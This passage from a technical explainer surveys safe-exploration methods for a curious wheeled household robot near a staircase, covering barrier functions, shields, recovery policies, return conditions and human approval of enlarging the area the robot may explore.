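Suppose α is 1 per second and the robot is 0.3 m from the stop line. The limit is then 0.3 m/s, so if the learner proposes 0.5 m/s, the filter sends 0.3 m/s instead. The limit falls as the robot gets closer. If the robot always drives as fast as the rule allows, it is 11 cm from the line after one second and 1.5 cm away after three, and in theory it never reaches the line.

The rule limits only the speed towards the line, so the robot may still drive away from the stairs or along the landing at 0.5 m/s. CORE, the camera-based system in the previous section, uses the same rule with a constant of 0.25 per second.

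A filter can also apply several barriers at once. *A Closed-Form Dual-Barrier CBF Safety Filter for Holonomic Robots* (2026) uses one for obstacles and one for unmapped space, each with its own minimum distance, and a command has to satisfy both. The robot builds its map as it explores, so floor is off limits until the map covers it. This would suit a curious robot that works from a list of permitted floor. However, the method is for robots that can move in any direction without turning. The example robot, like most wheeled robots, can't slide sideways, so its filter has to work with its forward speed and turning.

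### Why limited braking can defeat the rule

The plain rule assumes that the robot can change speed instantly, but the example robot needs 0.225 m to stop from its top speed. Whether the rule leaves that much room depends on α.

| α | Closest point at which the rule allows 0.5 m/s | If the robot brakes fully from there |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per second | 0.50 m from the stop line | It stops 0.275 m before the line |
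| 2 per second | 0.25 m | It stops 0.025 m before the line |
| 4 per second | 0.125 m | It stops 0.10 m past the line |

With α at 4 per second, the rule lets the robot keep its top speed until it is 0.125 m from the line, but the robot needs 0.225 m to stop. The allowances for position and map error might absorb the extra 0.10 m, but then they would no longer cover those errors. A faster robot could overshoot even with α at 1 per second. At 2 m/s, with the same brakes and delay, it would need 2.4 m to stop, but the rule would let it keep that speed until it was 2 m from the line.

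*Barrier-Based Safety Filtering for Quadrotor Flight in Cluttered Environments Under Acceleration Limits* (2026) describes the same problem for a drone, which can be clear of an obstacle but already approaching it too fast. The drone's controller sets its acceleration, which changes the distance only by first changing the speed. The filter therefore has to apply the barrier condition twice, first to the distance and then to the speed. For a robot driving straight at the line, with the same constant both times, this gives

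u ≤ α²h − 2αv,

where u is the acceleration towards the line.

When α is 1 per second and the robot is 0.3 m from the line, approaching it at 0.3 m/s, u can be at most −0.3 m/s², so the robot has to brake gently. When α is 4 per second and the robot is 0.125 m away, approaching at 0.5 m/s, u can be at most −2 m/s², which is twice the braking the example robot can manage. The second condition is therefore useful only if the designer chooses constants that keep the required braking within the robot's limit.

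This weakness may not show up in a simulation that doesn't limit the motors. *Scaling-Based Reciprocal Control Barrier Functions for Nonholonomic Mobile Robots* (2026) reports five simulations in which a robot that, like the example robot, could not move sideways never reached the obstacle. But the filter's largest command for one of the two control inputs ranged from about 16 to 149 between runs, and the simulated robot could deliver all of these values. According to the paper, these results do not show that the filter would work with real motors.

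For the example robot, the stopping-distance speed limit from the previous section is a better choice because it already accounts for the delay and the brakes. At 0.3 m from the stop line, it allows the full 0.5 m/s, while the plain rule with α at 1 per second allows 0.3 m/s.

### Shields and reachability analysis

#### Checking every action in advance

If the robot chooses from a short list of actions, designers can work out the safe ones before it starts. Researchers call the filter that blocks the other actions a shield. To build one for the example landing, the designer divides the floor into 0.1 m squares and marks the forbidden ones. For each remaining square and action, a program lists every square where the robot might end up, and bans the action if any of those squares is forbidden. If a square has no permitted actions left, the program marks it as forbidden too, and it repeats the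 check until nothing changes.

Suppose "forward" normally moves the robot 0.1 m but can carry it 0.2 m on a loose rug. The shield then bans "forward" in the last two squares before the line. This works only if the list of possible results is complete. If the rug can slide 0.3 m and the list omits this, the shield will allow a dangerous move.

The size of the table is another limit. The robot's centre can reach about 940 squares on the landing, which makes fewer than 4,000 pairs of square and action. If the shield also has to distinguish eight headings and five speeds, the table grows to about 150,000 entries.

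Lim, Reichenbach and Cully (2022), in *Learning to Walk Autonomously via Reset-Free Quality-Diversity*, used a similar check on longer movements. Their six-legged robot learned a collection of different ways to walk, without a person carrying it back to the start after each attempt. The designers marked the dangerous regions in advance. Before each attempt, a learned model predicted where the robot would end up, and the robot tried only movements that it expected to end in a safe place. Each position had a safety score,

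ε = (distance to the nearest danger − β) / (greatest distance − β),

where β is an offset that acts as a margin. The basic rule was that the score at the end of the movement had to be above zero. A stricter version required it to exceed ε(1 − ε), where ε is the score at the robot's current position.

On the example landing, β could be 0.675 m and the greatest distance 3.75 m. A robot in the middle of the landing, 2 m from the top step, would score 0.43. Under the stricter rule, its next movement would have to end more than 1.43 m from the stairs. A robot that started 1 m away could end only about 3 cm closer. The rule therefore allows less movement toward the stairs as the robot gets nearer to them.

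If the robot still ended up in a dangerous region, it chose a movement from its collection to get out. Lim and colleagues report that it learned a full collection of walking movements without anyone resetting it. But the dangerous regions were only marked on a flat floor, so the robot could walk out of them, which it could not do on a staircase. The robot also checked only where each movement was predicted to end, so it could approve one that passed through a dangerous region. It began with random movements to collect data for its model, which it would have to do away from any stairs.

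#### Working backwards from the fall

Reachability analysis starts from an accident and finds the set of states from which the robot could no longer avoid it. The calculation assumes the worst disturbance the designer considers possible, such as the slipperiest floor. The robot may enter any state outside the set.

For the example robot driving straight at the stop line, the stopping distance determines the set. At 0.5 m/s, the set includes every position less than 0.225 m from the line, and at 0.25 m/s, it includes every position less than about 0.08 m away. This method excludes no more than necessary if the model of the robot and the limit on disturbances are correct.

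The difficulty is the amount of calculation the method requires. If the designer divides the robot's two position coordinates, its heading and its speed into 50 values each, there are 6.25 million combinations to check. Adding an arm with two joints would raise the number to 15.6 billion. The 2026 dissertation on reachability uses learned estimates to make the method fast enough for real-time navigation, but these estimates can be wrong.

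### A recovery policy that takes over

Another way to protect the robot is to let the learner act freely until it gets into trouble, then give control to a second policy used only to make the robot safe. *Learning Locomotion Skills Safely in the Real World* (Yang, 2022) describes how Google tested this on a legged robot, which could easily fall and damage itself while learning.

The team defined a trigger set of states in which the robot was close to falling but could still recover, such as when its body was too low or tilted too far. When the robot entered this set, the recovery policy took over. An approximate model of the robot then predicted its next movements, and the learner got control back only when all the predicted states were safe. The team first chose the trigger set by calculating where the feet could land without making recovery impossible. They then adjusted it on the real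 robot while it made random movements. The learner received a penalty each time it triggered a recovery.

The robot learned three skills:

| Skill | Start of training | Falls while learning | Use of the recovery policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking with little energy | From scratch | None | Fell from 20% to nearly 0% |
| Walking with the left and right feet close together | From scratch | None | Decreased |
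| Balancing on two diagonal legs | Pre-trained in simulation | Four | Fell from about 82.5% to 67.5% |

In the second skill, the robot brought its feet to within 9 cm of each other, about 41% closer than normal. In the third, it learned to make up to four jumps on two legs, compared with one for the version trained only in simulation.

These results on a physical robot show that a learner can improve while a separate recovery policy prevents most of its falls. The four falls point to a weakness in this method, since it works only if the recovery policy can rescue the robot from every state in the trigger set. The team judged partly by trial and error whether it could. Yang also writes that the theoretical analysis ignored uncertainty in the model. A single fall down the example staircase would be unacceptable, though four falls onto a laboratory floor may be acceptable.

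The method is easier to apply to a wheeled robot. The example robot's recovery policy could brake and then back away, and its trigger set could be every state where it has only slightly more than its stopping distance left. If the trigger set began any closer, the recovery policy would take over too late.

### Learning in the movements that remain

Designers can also arrange the controls so that none of the learner's commands can break the rule. Lundell, Krug and colleagues (2018), in *Safe-To-Explore State Spaces*, did this for a robot arm with seven joints by ranking its tasks. The controller first made sure that the arm avoided obstacles and stayed within its joints' limits, then let the learner use only the freedom of movement that remained. The arm therefore still avoided obstacles when random exploration changed how it reached for something.

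The method was tested in simulation on a reaching task. Each version of the method was given ten trials of up to 300 attempts, and a trial failed if the robot's arm hit anything.

| Higher-ranked tasks | Trials with a collision | Trials in which the arm learned the task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Avoid the obstacle | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Avoid the obstacle and keep the hand on a plane | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10, after 84.4 attempts on average |

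Obstacle avoidance prevented collisions but did not help the arm learn. Confining the hand to a plane cut the number of values to be learned from 747 to 98, and the arm then succeeded every time. The plane may not account for all of the improvement, because Lundell and colleagues also used a much lower setting for random variation in that version. They also tested the method on a real arm with a grasping task.

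The approach assumes that the designer knows where the obstacle is and that the robot has more ways to move than its task requires. A seven-jointed arm can usually reach an object in many ways, but the example robot can control only its forward speed and its turning. If it faces the stairs at the stop line, it can turn or reverse, but it has no other way to go forward.

#### Directional constraints

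Magliano and colleagues improved a related method called ATACOM, which converts each of the learner's commands into one that moves the robot along the boundary instead of through it. Near the boundary, the original version also weakened commands that would have moved the robot away from it, so a robot close to the line on the example landing would have had trouble backing off. For each constraint, the new version calculates whether a command would bring the robot closer to breaking it, and ignores the constraint if not.

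They compared the two versions on simulated air hockey, with a full robot arm and a simpler flat one, and on a drone that had to follow a moving target round a pillar. They ran each experiment 15 times with different random starting values. The robots learned faster with directional constraints in every task and generally performed better at the end. Both versions had close to zero violations. The new one usually had about as many or fewer, except in the earliest stage of training, when it gave the robots more freedom to move.

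That exception would matter on a landing, where the robot must avoid serious violations at every stage. Magliano and colleagues suggest that some small violations in the full air hockey task came from faster movements combined with a model that left out the motors' torque. The safety guarantee holds only if the model and the constraints are exact, and the researchers have not yet tested the new version on a physical robot. The plain barrier rule already has the same advantage, since it limits only movement towards the line.

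### Choosing the fallback action

Every filter needs a fallback for when it can't find a safe version of the proposed action. A wheeled base can brake and stay still. The brakes should engage automatically when the power fails, because a robot with free-running wheels would coast and could roll towards the stairs on a sloping floor.

The filter also has to make sure that the fallback will still work after the next action. Suppose the learner's "forward" action moves the example robot 0.1 m at top speed and the filter can't interrupt it. The robot needs 0.1 m for the action and 0.225 m to stop, so the filter should block the action unless the stop line is at least 0.325 m away. If the filter next checks when the robot is 0.225 m from the line, it can allow only braking.

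Stopping can leave the robot stuck, because the learner may keep choosing the same forbidden move. After blocking the move a few times, the filter could reverse the robot slowly along the path it has just driven. That floor was safe a few seconds ago, but a cat may have moved onto it since, so the robot needs sensors at the back.

A robot that balances on two wheels or legs needs a different fallback, because it falls over when its power is cut. If its weight is centred 0.5 m above the wheels and it is leaning by 1°, it will topple to 45° in roughly a second. Even in ordinary braking, the robot has to lean back by about 6° to slow down at 1 m/s². It does this by first driving its wheels about 5 cm ahead of its centre of weight, which brings them closer to the stairs before the robot begins to slow down.

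The fallback for such a robot has to be an active movement that keeps it stable, such as slowing down while balancing, lowering its body or putting down another support. For example, if Google's robot started to fall while practising balancing on two legs, it put its two raised legs down and outwards to form a wider base.

An active fallback needs motors, sensors and software, any of which may not work after a fault, so the designer should also plan for a complete loss of power. A balancing robot falls over when it loses power. If it is 1 m tall, its top can land 1 m ahead of its wheels, which is further than the example robot's margin of 0.675 m. The margin for a balancing robot should include its height, or the robot should explore near stairs only on a tether held by a person.

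### Whether the learner comes to depend on the filter

A common objection to filters is that the learner never observes what would have happened without them. Suppose the learner proposes "forward" at the stop line and the filter brakes. If the learner records the outcome as the result of "forward", it will learn that driving toward the stairs is harmless. If the filter failed, the robot would then be more dangerous than an untrained one.

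The filter's records can help with this. When the filter overrides "forward" by braking, the learner should attribute the outcome to braking, since that is what the robot did. This prevents a wrong conclusion about "forward" but doesn't discourage the learner from proposing it again. A penalty for each intervention does discourage it, without requiring a fall, and the filter can intervene hundreds of times without damage. With such a penalty, Google's robot almost stopped needing recovery in ordinary walking. On two legs, however, it still relied on the recovery policy about two-thirds of the time, so removing the policy would probably have led to many falls.

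Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, tested directly what happens when the interventions stop. They trained real robot arms on six tasks: inserting a plug, inserting a USB connector, hanging up three different objects and opening a drawer. A person demonstrated each task once, keeping a safe distance from obstacles. Simple geometric rules then corrected the learner:

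- If the hand strayed more than 2 cm from the nearest part of the demonstrated path, the system guided it back to within 0.5 cm, as long as this did not mean going backwards.
- If the hand made almost no progress near the object for 20 steps, the system moved it to a safe point and replayed part of the demonstration.
- Once the robot completed a task with fewer than ten interventions, the system switched all further interventions off.

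The learner stored the corrected movements as training data, together with the demonstration and its own attempts. Liu and colleagues then tested each finished policy 50 times with every intervention disabled. Every trial succeeded on all six tasks.

For comparison, an ordinary learning method given 20 demonstrations and the same training time succeeded in 20 of 50 attempts with the USB connector, 6 of 50 at one of the hanging tasks and none at the other four tasks. Another method, in which a person watched and corrected the robot, also reached 50 out of 50. The automatic rules needed no more training time than this method on five of the six tasks. Hanging up a spoon, for example, took 35 minutes of training with the rules and 70 with a person correcting the robot.

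The objection was partly right, though, because permanent intervention can make a learner dependent. When the team left the interventions on throughout training for the drawer task, performance peaked at about 19,500 steps and then got worse. Liu and colleagues attribute this to reliance on the corrections and to recoveries that the system triggered by mistake when the robot was only moving slowly. In a different experiment, they varied the plug's starting position by up to 3 cm and again kept the interventions on throughout training. That policy still did better than the ordinary method when tested without interventions.

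The way an intervention ends also matters. When the team removed the recovery rule but kept the guidance along the path, the robot did worse than with no interventions, because the guidance sometimes led it into positions where it got stuck. A filter that pushes the example robot away from the stairs could similarly wedge it behind a chair.

These results support using interventions as training data, but Liu and colleagues did not test the system without that data, so it is unclear how much the data contributed. Their interventions showed the arm how to complete its task, whereas a filter that brakes a robot at the stop line near a staircase shows it only where it can't go. The experiments measured task success and did not count collisions.

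A learner may also keep trying an action that the filter blocks because that action would earn more reward. When Magliano and colleagues trained robots without constraints, the finished policies in the drone task and one version of air hockey still broke the safety rules and scored better by doing so. A curious robot could have the same incentive if it expects a novelty reward for reaching the floor beyond the top step, because a working filter keeps that floor from becoming familiar. The filter beside a staircase should therefore stay on after training, even if the learner has stopped triggering it.

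## Enlarging the permitted area as the robot learns

A safety filter enforces whatever boundary it receives, and a boundary drawn before the robot has moved is usually too tight. Designers who don't yet know how well a robot tracks its own position have to assume a large error. They also leave out unsurveyed rooms, and their survey software may reject good floor, as Mozzarelli and colleagues' software did. The boundary restricts a curious robot more as time passes, because less of the area inside it is new to the robot.

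The usual remedy is to start small and widen the area in steps:

1. A person checks a small area, such as the floor around the charger, and the robot starts there.
2. The robot drives to the rim of the area and measures what lies around it.
3. Software uses the measurements to certify neighbouring places as safe.
4. It adds a certified place to the permitted area only if the robot can get there over permitted floor and can get back again.
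5. The robot repeats steps 2 to 4 until no new place passes.

### The return condition

A safety check has to cover the robot's whole route home, because the robot can get stuck even if each step is safe. Suppose a house has a sunken room 3 cm below the hall, and the example robot's wheels can climb a ledge of only 1.5 cm. Rolling down releases about 6 J, a little over twice the energy of bumping into a wall at top speed, so the jolt does no harm. The hall and the room are both flat, and every move passes a safety check. But the robot can't get out until somebody lifts it. If the room also had a ramp up to the hall, the same ledge would be acceptable because the robot could drive back.

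Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, turned this idea into a formal requirement. Most exploration algorithms assume that the world is ergodic, meaning that the robot can eventually reach any state from any other, and so can reverse any mistake. This assumption fails for a robot that can break or get trapped, so Moldovan and Abbeel restrict the robot to behavior that leaves it able to return home.

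Suppose the robot leaves its home state under an exploration policy, and its owner recalls it at an unpredictable time T, when it is in state S. The exploration policy meets the return condition at safety level δ if there is a return policy for which

E[P(the robot gets home from S by following the return policy)] ≥ δ.

E is the average over everything the robot is unsure about: when the recall comes, where the robot will be then, and which possible version of the house is real. With δ at 0.98, at least 98 recalls in 100 should end with the robot at home.

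Moldovan and Abbeel also show why some simpler definitions fail. Their counterexamples are abstract diagrams, but each has a household equivalent.

Whether a place is safe can depend on how often the robot's policy takes it there. A simpler definition, which labels each place as safe or unsafe, leaves this out. Suppose a worn door threshold traps the robot once in 100 crossings. The robot has a 99% chance of crossing once without getting trapped, but only a 61% chance of crossing 50 times without getting trapped.

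A weaker condition requires only that some way back exists. If a sunken room has two exits, one to the hall and one to the cellar stairs, and the robot doesn't know which is which, a way back exists but the robot has only an even chance of choosing it. The return condition avoids this problem by requiring a single return policy that works well across all the possibilities.

Averaging the possibilities into a single model can also overestimate the chance of success. If a door is equally likely to be locked or unlocked, the robot has a 50% chance of opening it however often it pushes, because a locked door stays locked. In the averaged model, each push has a separate 50% chance of opening the door, so ten pushes would almost certainly succeed.

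Checking the exact condition is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. Moldovan and Abbeel's algorithm therefore enforces a stricter condition that is quick to check. On a grid of 5,000 squares, the algorithm took about 6 seconds to plan each step at a safety level of 0.98, compared with 1.6 seconds for unrestricted exploration.

The first tests of the safe explorer used small simulated worlds full of one-way ledges. Each square had a height from 1 to 5, and the agent could see only the heights of the squares next to it. It could descend any number of levels but climb only one at a time. In one world, an explorer based on R-max trapped itself on its third move. The safe explorer rejected a move because it had found no way back, then looked at more of the map and made the move once it had found a return path. In another world, a move had a 0.8 chance of leaving a way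 back. The safe explorer rejected it with δ at 1 and accepted it at a lower setting, although the stricter condition doubled the estimated risk.

In randomly generated worlds, the agent explored a larger share of the squares with the return condition than without it, because the unrestricted explorers kept getting stuck. The same thing happened in a simulation based on real Martian terrain, where the unrestricted explorer soon entered a crater and couldn't leave. In that simulation, however, the safe explorer learned less as δ rose. A version that used the averaged model did as badly as the unrestricted one, even with δ at 0.98.

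### Certifying places by smoothness

The return condition says nothing about how to judge a place the robot has never visited. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, approached this by assuming that safety changes gradually from place to place. If the robot measures a safety value r at one spot, with an error of at most ε, and the value can change by at most L per metre, then the value at a distance d from that spot is at least r − ε − Ld. The software can certify the new place if

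r − ε − Ld ≥ h,

where h is the lowest acceptable value.

Distance to the edge of the stairs is a convenient safety value because moving a metre cannot bring the robot more than a metre closer to the edge, so L is exactly 1. Suppose the robot reads a distance of 0.5 m with an error of up to 0.1 m. If we treat the robot as a point and set h to zero, this reading is enough to certify every position within 0.4 m of the robot as safe.

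For the real robot, h has to be the margin of 0.675 m. From the middle of the example landing, a reading of 2 m with the same error certifies positions up to 2 − 0.1 − 0.675 = 1.225 m away. If the robot then drives as far as it is allowed towards the stairs and takes another reading, it gets 0.775 m, which certifies no further positions. The permitted area therefore stops growing 0.1 m short of the margin, a gap equal to the sensor's error. A more accurate sensor would let the robot explore more of the floor under the same safety rule.

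SafeMDP, an algorithm by Turchetta and colleagues, estimates how safe each place is with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that predicts the value at an unvisited place from nearby measurements. The prediction becomes more uncertain with distance from those measurements. SafeMDP certifies a place only if even the worst value in its predicted range is acceptable. It then excludes any place the robot can't reach and return from while staying on certified ground.

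The order of the measurements matters too. SafeMDP sends the robot, by the shortest safe path, to the most uncertain permitted place where a good reading could show that new ground is safe. Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the robot explores everything it can safely reach without entering an unsafe state. The proof assumes that the robot starts somewhere safe, that it always moves exactly as commanded and that the safety value is as smooth as the model specifies.

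#### The test on Martian terrain

The tests of SafeMDP simulated a rover on a 120 m by 70 m area of Mars, using height data from an orbiting camera. The rover started on fairly level ground, with a hill it couldn't climb on one side and a crater it couldn't leave on the other. It could manage slopes of up to 30°, but the software set the limit at 25°, or a climb of 0.47 m between neighbouring 1 m squares. Each version ran for 525 rounds or until it attempted an unsafe move.

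| Version | Result |
|---|---|
| Full SafeMDP | Explored over 80% of the safely reachable area with no unsafe move |
| Without the search for measurements that could open new ground | No unsafe move, but explored only a small part of the area |
| Without the return condition | Soon reached a place with no safe path onward |
| Without the slope limit | Crossed the rim of the crater and attempted an unsafe move |
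| Random moves | Attempted an unsafe move after some exploration |

The slope limit applied only to climbing, so it allowed every descent, including the one into the crater. Only the return condition kept the rover out of the crater. On the example landing, the same slope limit would allow the robot to roll over the top step.

These results come from one site, and Turchetta and colleagues had to tune the model's settings to get both safety and good coverage. They also used a less cautious confidence setting than their proof requires. Designers can't safely tune a real robot beside a staircase by trial and error, as they can a simulated rover.

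### Why smoothness fails at the top step

At the edge of a stair, floor height falls by 0.18 m over no horizontal distance, so no finite value of L describes the change. Turchetta and colleagues acknowledge that certification without prior knowledge is impossible if the safety value can jump.

The jump in height at a stair remains a problem even if the floor is divided into square cells. On a map with 5 cm cells, the first riser appears as a change of 0.18 m over 0.05 m, so L must be at least 3.6 m per metre. If the robot can tolerate a height difference of 1.5 cm, one exact measurement would certify only 4 mm of floor ahead. That is less than a tenth of a cell, so the robot would never leave its charger. Smaller cells would require an even larger L.

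If the designer instead chose a value of L suitable for ramps, such as 0.27 for a slope of 15°, the robot could explore freely. But after measuring the height right at the edge, it would certify more than 5 cm of empty air as safe.

A Gaussian process gives the same wrong prediction with more confidence. Suppose it is set up for floor heights that vary by about 2 cm and stay similar over about half a metre, which is reasonable for a landing. After one exact measurement at the edge, a standard model predicts that the floor 10 cm further on is level, with a standard deviation of 0.4 cm. The first tread is actually 18 cm lower, or 45 standard deviations away. Measurements of the flat landing contain no sign of the drop, so taking more of them would only increase the model's confidence that the floor continues.

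Measuring distance to the edge avoids the jump, but the robot can do this only after detecting the edge. If the software records a missed edge as a long distance, this is worse than having no measurement, because it enlarges the permitted area. A detector that misses more edges will enlarge it more. Suppose the robot is 1 m from the stairs and its camera fails to detect them. If the software records "no edge within 2 m", it will certify positions up to 1.225 m away as safe, including some up to 0.225 m beyond the top step.

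On household floors, it is safer to let the robot enter only areas its sensors have measured directly. The software could require a height reading in every map cell and compare each cell with its neighbours, as Murarka and Kuipers do for whole surfaces. Cells without a reading would stay off limits. The robot could then no longer judge floor it can't see, but indoors it can usually drive a little closer and look. Assuming smoothness is still useful for quantities that change gradually, such as the distance to a staircase that a person has marked on the map.

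### Allowing for uncertain motion

SafeMDP assumes that the robot moves exactly as commanded, but a real robot may skid on a rug. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to robots whose movements are partly random.

The method adds a place to the permitted area only if it passes three tests. The place must be safe. Every place the robot might end up while trying to get there must also be safe. And the robot must be able to return even if it slips again, so at each point it needs an action that might bring it closer to home and cannot take it off certified ground. It can then keep trying until it gets back.

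Like the shield in the previous section, this method accounts for every place a slip might take the robot. It also requires a way home from each of those places, and its permitted area grows with each measurement instead of staying fixed.

Shinde and colleagues assume that the designer knows how likely each slip is, that the robot always knows its own position and that danger changes smoothly. They tested the method on a simulated ground robot in eight areas with hazards such as craters and quicksand. The robot moved as intended only 35% of the time and otherwise drifted diagonally. It reached its goal in all 80 trials and never crossed the danger threshold. With an earlier method that ignored this randomness, the robot crossed the threshold in 52 of the 80, even though Shinde and colleagues had modified that method to check the robot's next intended position and replan.

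These hazards were much easier to detect than a staircase. The simulated robot had a sensor that measured danger directly, and the reading rose as the robot approached the centre of a hazard. A crater with sloping sides might give a similar gradual warning, but a landing is flat right up to the top step.

The version of the method for a continuous floor, rather than a grid, also drops the guarantee that the robot can return, because tracking exact sets of safe positions became impractical. In 425 simulated runs, the robot reached the goal in 299 and crossed the danger threshold in 29. With the earlier method, it crossed the threshold in about half of the runs. Shinde and colleagues attribute most of the remaining violations to poorly chosen settings for the Gaussian process. That is plausible, but designers would have trouble choosing better settings for an unfamiliar house.

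### Starting from a cautious policy

Another approach enlarges what the robot may do instead of where it may go. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) presents SOOPER, an algorithm that starts with a safe but conservative policy, which designers can train in a simulator or from recorded driving. The example robot's initial policy might be to drive slowly and stay a metre from the stairs. SOOPER lets a learner try to improve on this policy and goes back to it when necessary.

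SOOPER gives each attempt, or episode, a budget d for harm. Before each action, it adds up the harm so far and a pessimistic estimate of the harm still to come if the robot takes the action and then follows the cautious policy. The learner may act only if

harm so far + γᵗ × pessimistic estimate of future harm < d,

where t is the number of steps taken and γ is the discount factor. Otherwise the cautious policy takes over.

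SOOPER's estimate is pessimistic because it adds a penalty wherever its learned model of the robot's movement is uncertain. As the robot collects data, the uncertainty shrinks and the penalty falls, so SOOPER allows actions it would have blocked earlier. The robot might at first stay 1 m from the stairs, then later pass at 0.8 m once the model predicts its movements there well.

Most of the trial and error happens inside the learned model. A simulated attempt ends as soon as the cautious policy would have taken over, and the learner receives only the reward the cautious policy would be expected to earn from there. This teaches it to find better routes that don't trigger the takeover. The learner also earns a bonus for visiting situations where the model is uncertain, which helps to enlarge the set of safe policies.

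In five simulated tasks, SOOPER stayed within its budget throughout training. A further experiment compared the cautious policy with a fallback that only braked. Both kept the robot within its budget, but the robot learned faster with the cautious policy, which already encoded some information about reaching the goal. A fallback that drives somewhere useful may therefore be better for an exploring robot than one that only stops.

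Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the average harm per episode stays within the budget. Individual failures are still possible, as in ordinary constrained reinforcement learning, and they list limits on particular dangerous states as future work. The proof also assumes that the robot's next state depends smoothly on its current state and action, but at the top step, a difference of 1 cm can determine whether the robot stays on the landing or falls 2.6 m.

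### Requiring several models to agree

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) accounts for uncertainty about how the robot moves by using many models, all consistent with the data so far. The robot tries a new policy only if every model predicts expected harm within a slightly tightened limit. New data rule out some of the models' predictions, so the remaining predictions differ less and more policies pass.

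The method also requires each new policy to visit enough uncertain situations. If the best-looking route already does so, the robot doesn't have to take detours in search of novelty. When no safe policy can meet the requirement, exploration ends and the permitted area stops growing.

The guarantee depends on having enough models that at least one is close to the truth. Vignola and colleagues give a formula for the number needed, which can be very large. With four state variables and moderately favourable made-up values for the other terms, 99% confidence would require about 750,000 models. They used 30 in their main simulations and found that this was enough in practice.

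The tasks in those simulations were swinging up a pendulum and balancing a pole on a cart. The method stayed within its limits on both, while a version that checked only the average model broke them on both. As in the locked-door problem, an average can hide the one possibility that causes the accident.

Agreement between models is weak evidence that their prediction is right if they all learned from the same incomplete data. Thirty models trained on a flat landing could all predict that driving forward at the top step moves the robot another 0.1 m. The theory rules this out by assuming that the designer's prior model is accurate to within a known bound. For a staircase, the designer would already have to know about the drop.

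The proof of near-best performance covers only policies the robot can reach from its starting policy through a continuous series of safe ones. In a house, a safe room may therefore stay off limits if the only route to it crosses dangerous floor.

### Tests on real robots

All three 2026 methods have run on real hardware.

| Source | Robot and task | Amount of testing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shinde and colleagues | An arm pushing between cans of different weights | Two layouts | Reached the far side both times without tipping a can too far |
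| Wendl and colleagues | A remote-controlled race car avoiding three tyres | Five training runs from a simulator-trained policy, and five from a policy trained on recorded driving | Stayed within its budget; roughly doubled the reward of the simulator-trained policy |
| Vignola and colleagues | A race car with a similar task | Three training runs of 75 episodes | Stayed within its budget and improved on its starting policy |

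None of these robots faced a real drop, and the two studies from 2012 and 2016 were entirely simulated.

The race cars are the most demanding of these tests, since the controller acted 60 times a second and had to handle delays. But hitting a tyre does little harm. Vignola and colleagues set the budget to allow light contact, and the car could keep learning after a bump. They also used only five neural networks as models on the car, a setup their proof does not cover.

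Both race-car methods assume that the robot returns to a starting position after each episode, so the experiments didn't test whether the car could get back by itself. That ability is the main requirement for a robot exploring an empty house. The arm experiment used the continuous version of Safe Stochastic Explorer, which also doesn't guarantee that the robot can return.

### Who should approve an enlargement

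The software could enlarge the permitted area automatically whenever its own tests pass, or it could propose an enlargement and wait for a person to approve it. Automatic enlargement is quicker and doesn't require anyone to be home. However, a robot that has run out of permitted places to explore can keep going by accepting weaker evidence that a new area is safe, and Shinde and colleagues measured the effects of doing this.

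Their software normally certifies a place as safe only if its predicted danger, plus a set number of standard deviations, is below the threshold. In one version, whenever the robot found nowhere new to go, the software reduced the number of standard deviations by 1%, down to a minimum of 1.45. At that minimum, a place that only just passed would have about a 7% chance of being unsafe, even if the model were perfectly calibrated.

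| Over 425 simulated runs | Standard fixed | Standard relaxed automatically |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | 299 | 376 |
| Crossed the danger threshold | 29 | 42 |

The robot succeeded more often, but the number of violations rose by almost half. That might be a good trade if the hazard is spilled cereal, but with a staircase it would mean 13 more falls. Shinde and colleagues also suggest reporting the proposed relaxation to a user, who could decide whether to allow it before the robot moves, but they did not test this.

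It helps to ask a person before enlarging the area, because someone standing in a doorway recognizes a staircase at once, even when the robot's camera shows only an edge and a distant wall. That person doesn't know how far the robot's position estimate drifts or how long the robot takes to stop on that carpet, but the robot's logs record both. A good request for approval would show the new area on the map with these measurements and ask the person to go and look at the floor.

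People will stop checking requests to enlarge the area if the robot sends them too often. Nobody would inspect the landing's roughly 940 squares one by one, but one request per room is manageable. The robot could make small enlargements without asking if a mistake would be harmless.

| Enlargement | Evidence required | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Floor behind furniture, in a surveyed room with no drop | A height reading in every cell, from two positions, and a permitted route back | Software |
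| A new room, or floor behind a newly opened door | The same readings, and an inspection by someone using the hazard list | A person |
| Floor beyond a one-way ledge | A different route back, which the robot has already driven with someone watching | A person |
| A narrower margin beside the stairs | Logged position errors and stopping distances on that floor, and trial approaches on a tether | A person |
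| The staircase itself | No evidence from exploration is enough | Nobody |

Caution near the stairs also gives up little floor space. If the logs showed that the robot's position error never exceeded 0.08 m, the designer could use that figure instead of the assumed 0.15 m and reduce the margin from 0.675 m to 0.605 m. This would add 0.21 m², less than 2% of the landing. Opening a 12 m² bedroom would add more than fifty times as much floor and give the robot far more to explore.

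The learner should have no part in certifying floor as safe. If it is rewarded for novelty, every enlargement lets it collect more reward, so relying on its predictions would bias certification towards enlarging the area. The certification software should use sensor readings directly, with settings that the learner can't change.

The software should be able to remove floor from the permitted area without a person's approval. If a cliff sensor detects a drop inside the area, the software should close the surrounding floor immediately and keep it closed until someone has found out what triggered the sensor.

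## What a boundary costs in discovery

Designers give a robot curiosity so that it will find things they didn't anticipate, but they have to set its boundary before it starts exploring, so they can't know exactly what the boundary will keep it from finding. For example, a robot kept away from the stairs might miss nothing useful on the floor below, or it might miss most of what its owner will later want it to know.

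Baldassarre and colleagues offer a way to measure the loss. A curious robot first explores with no assigned task, then attempts tasks drawn at random from everything a user might ask for in that environment. Its average score on those tasks measures how useful its exploration was, and the loss is the amount by which a boundary lowers that average. Suppose an owner might ask for any of 50 tasks, five of which take place downstairs. A robot that has never left the upper floor may fail those five, lowering its score by up to 10%, but a robot disabled by a fall early in its exploration would fail all 50. The weakness of this measure is that somebody has to list the tasks, so it leaves out discoveries that nobody anticipated.

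### Lost places, skills and time

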